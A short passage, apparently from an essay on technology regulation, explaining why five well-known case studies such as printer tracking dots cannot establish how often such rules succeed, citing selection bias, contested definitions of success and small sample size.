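These five cases can't establish a success rate. They are well known and were chosen because they seemed relevant, and schemes that failed quietly are less likely to be included. Which cases succeeded is also debatable, since the tracking dots were a success if the goal was to get them into printers but a disappointment if it was to stop counterfeiting. Even if three of the five counted as successes and the cases were a random sample, which they aren't, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. With so few cases and at least five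 possible explanations, one could find some support for almost any theory about what makes these rules work.
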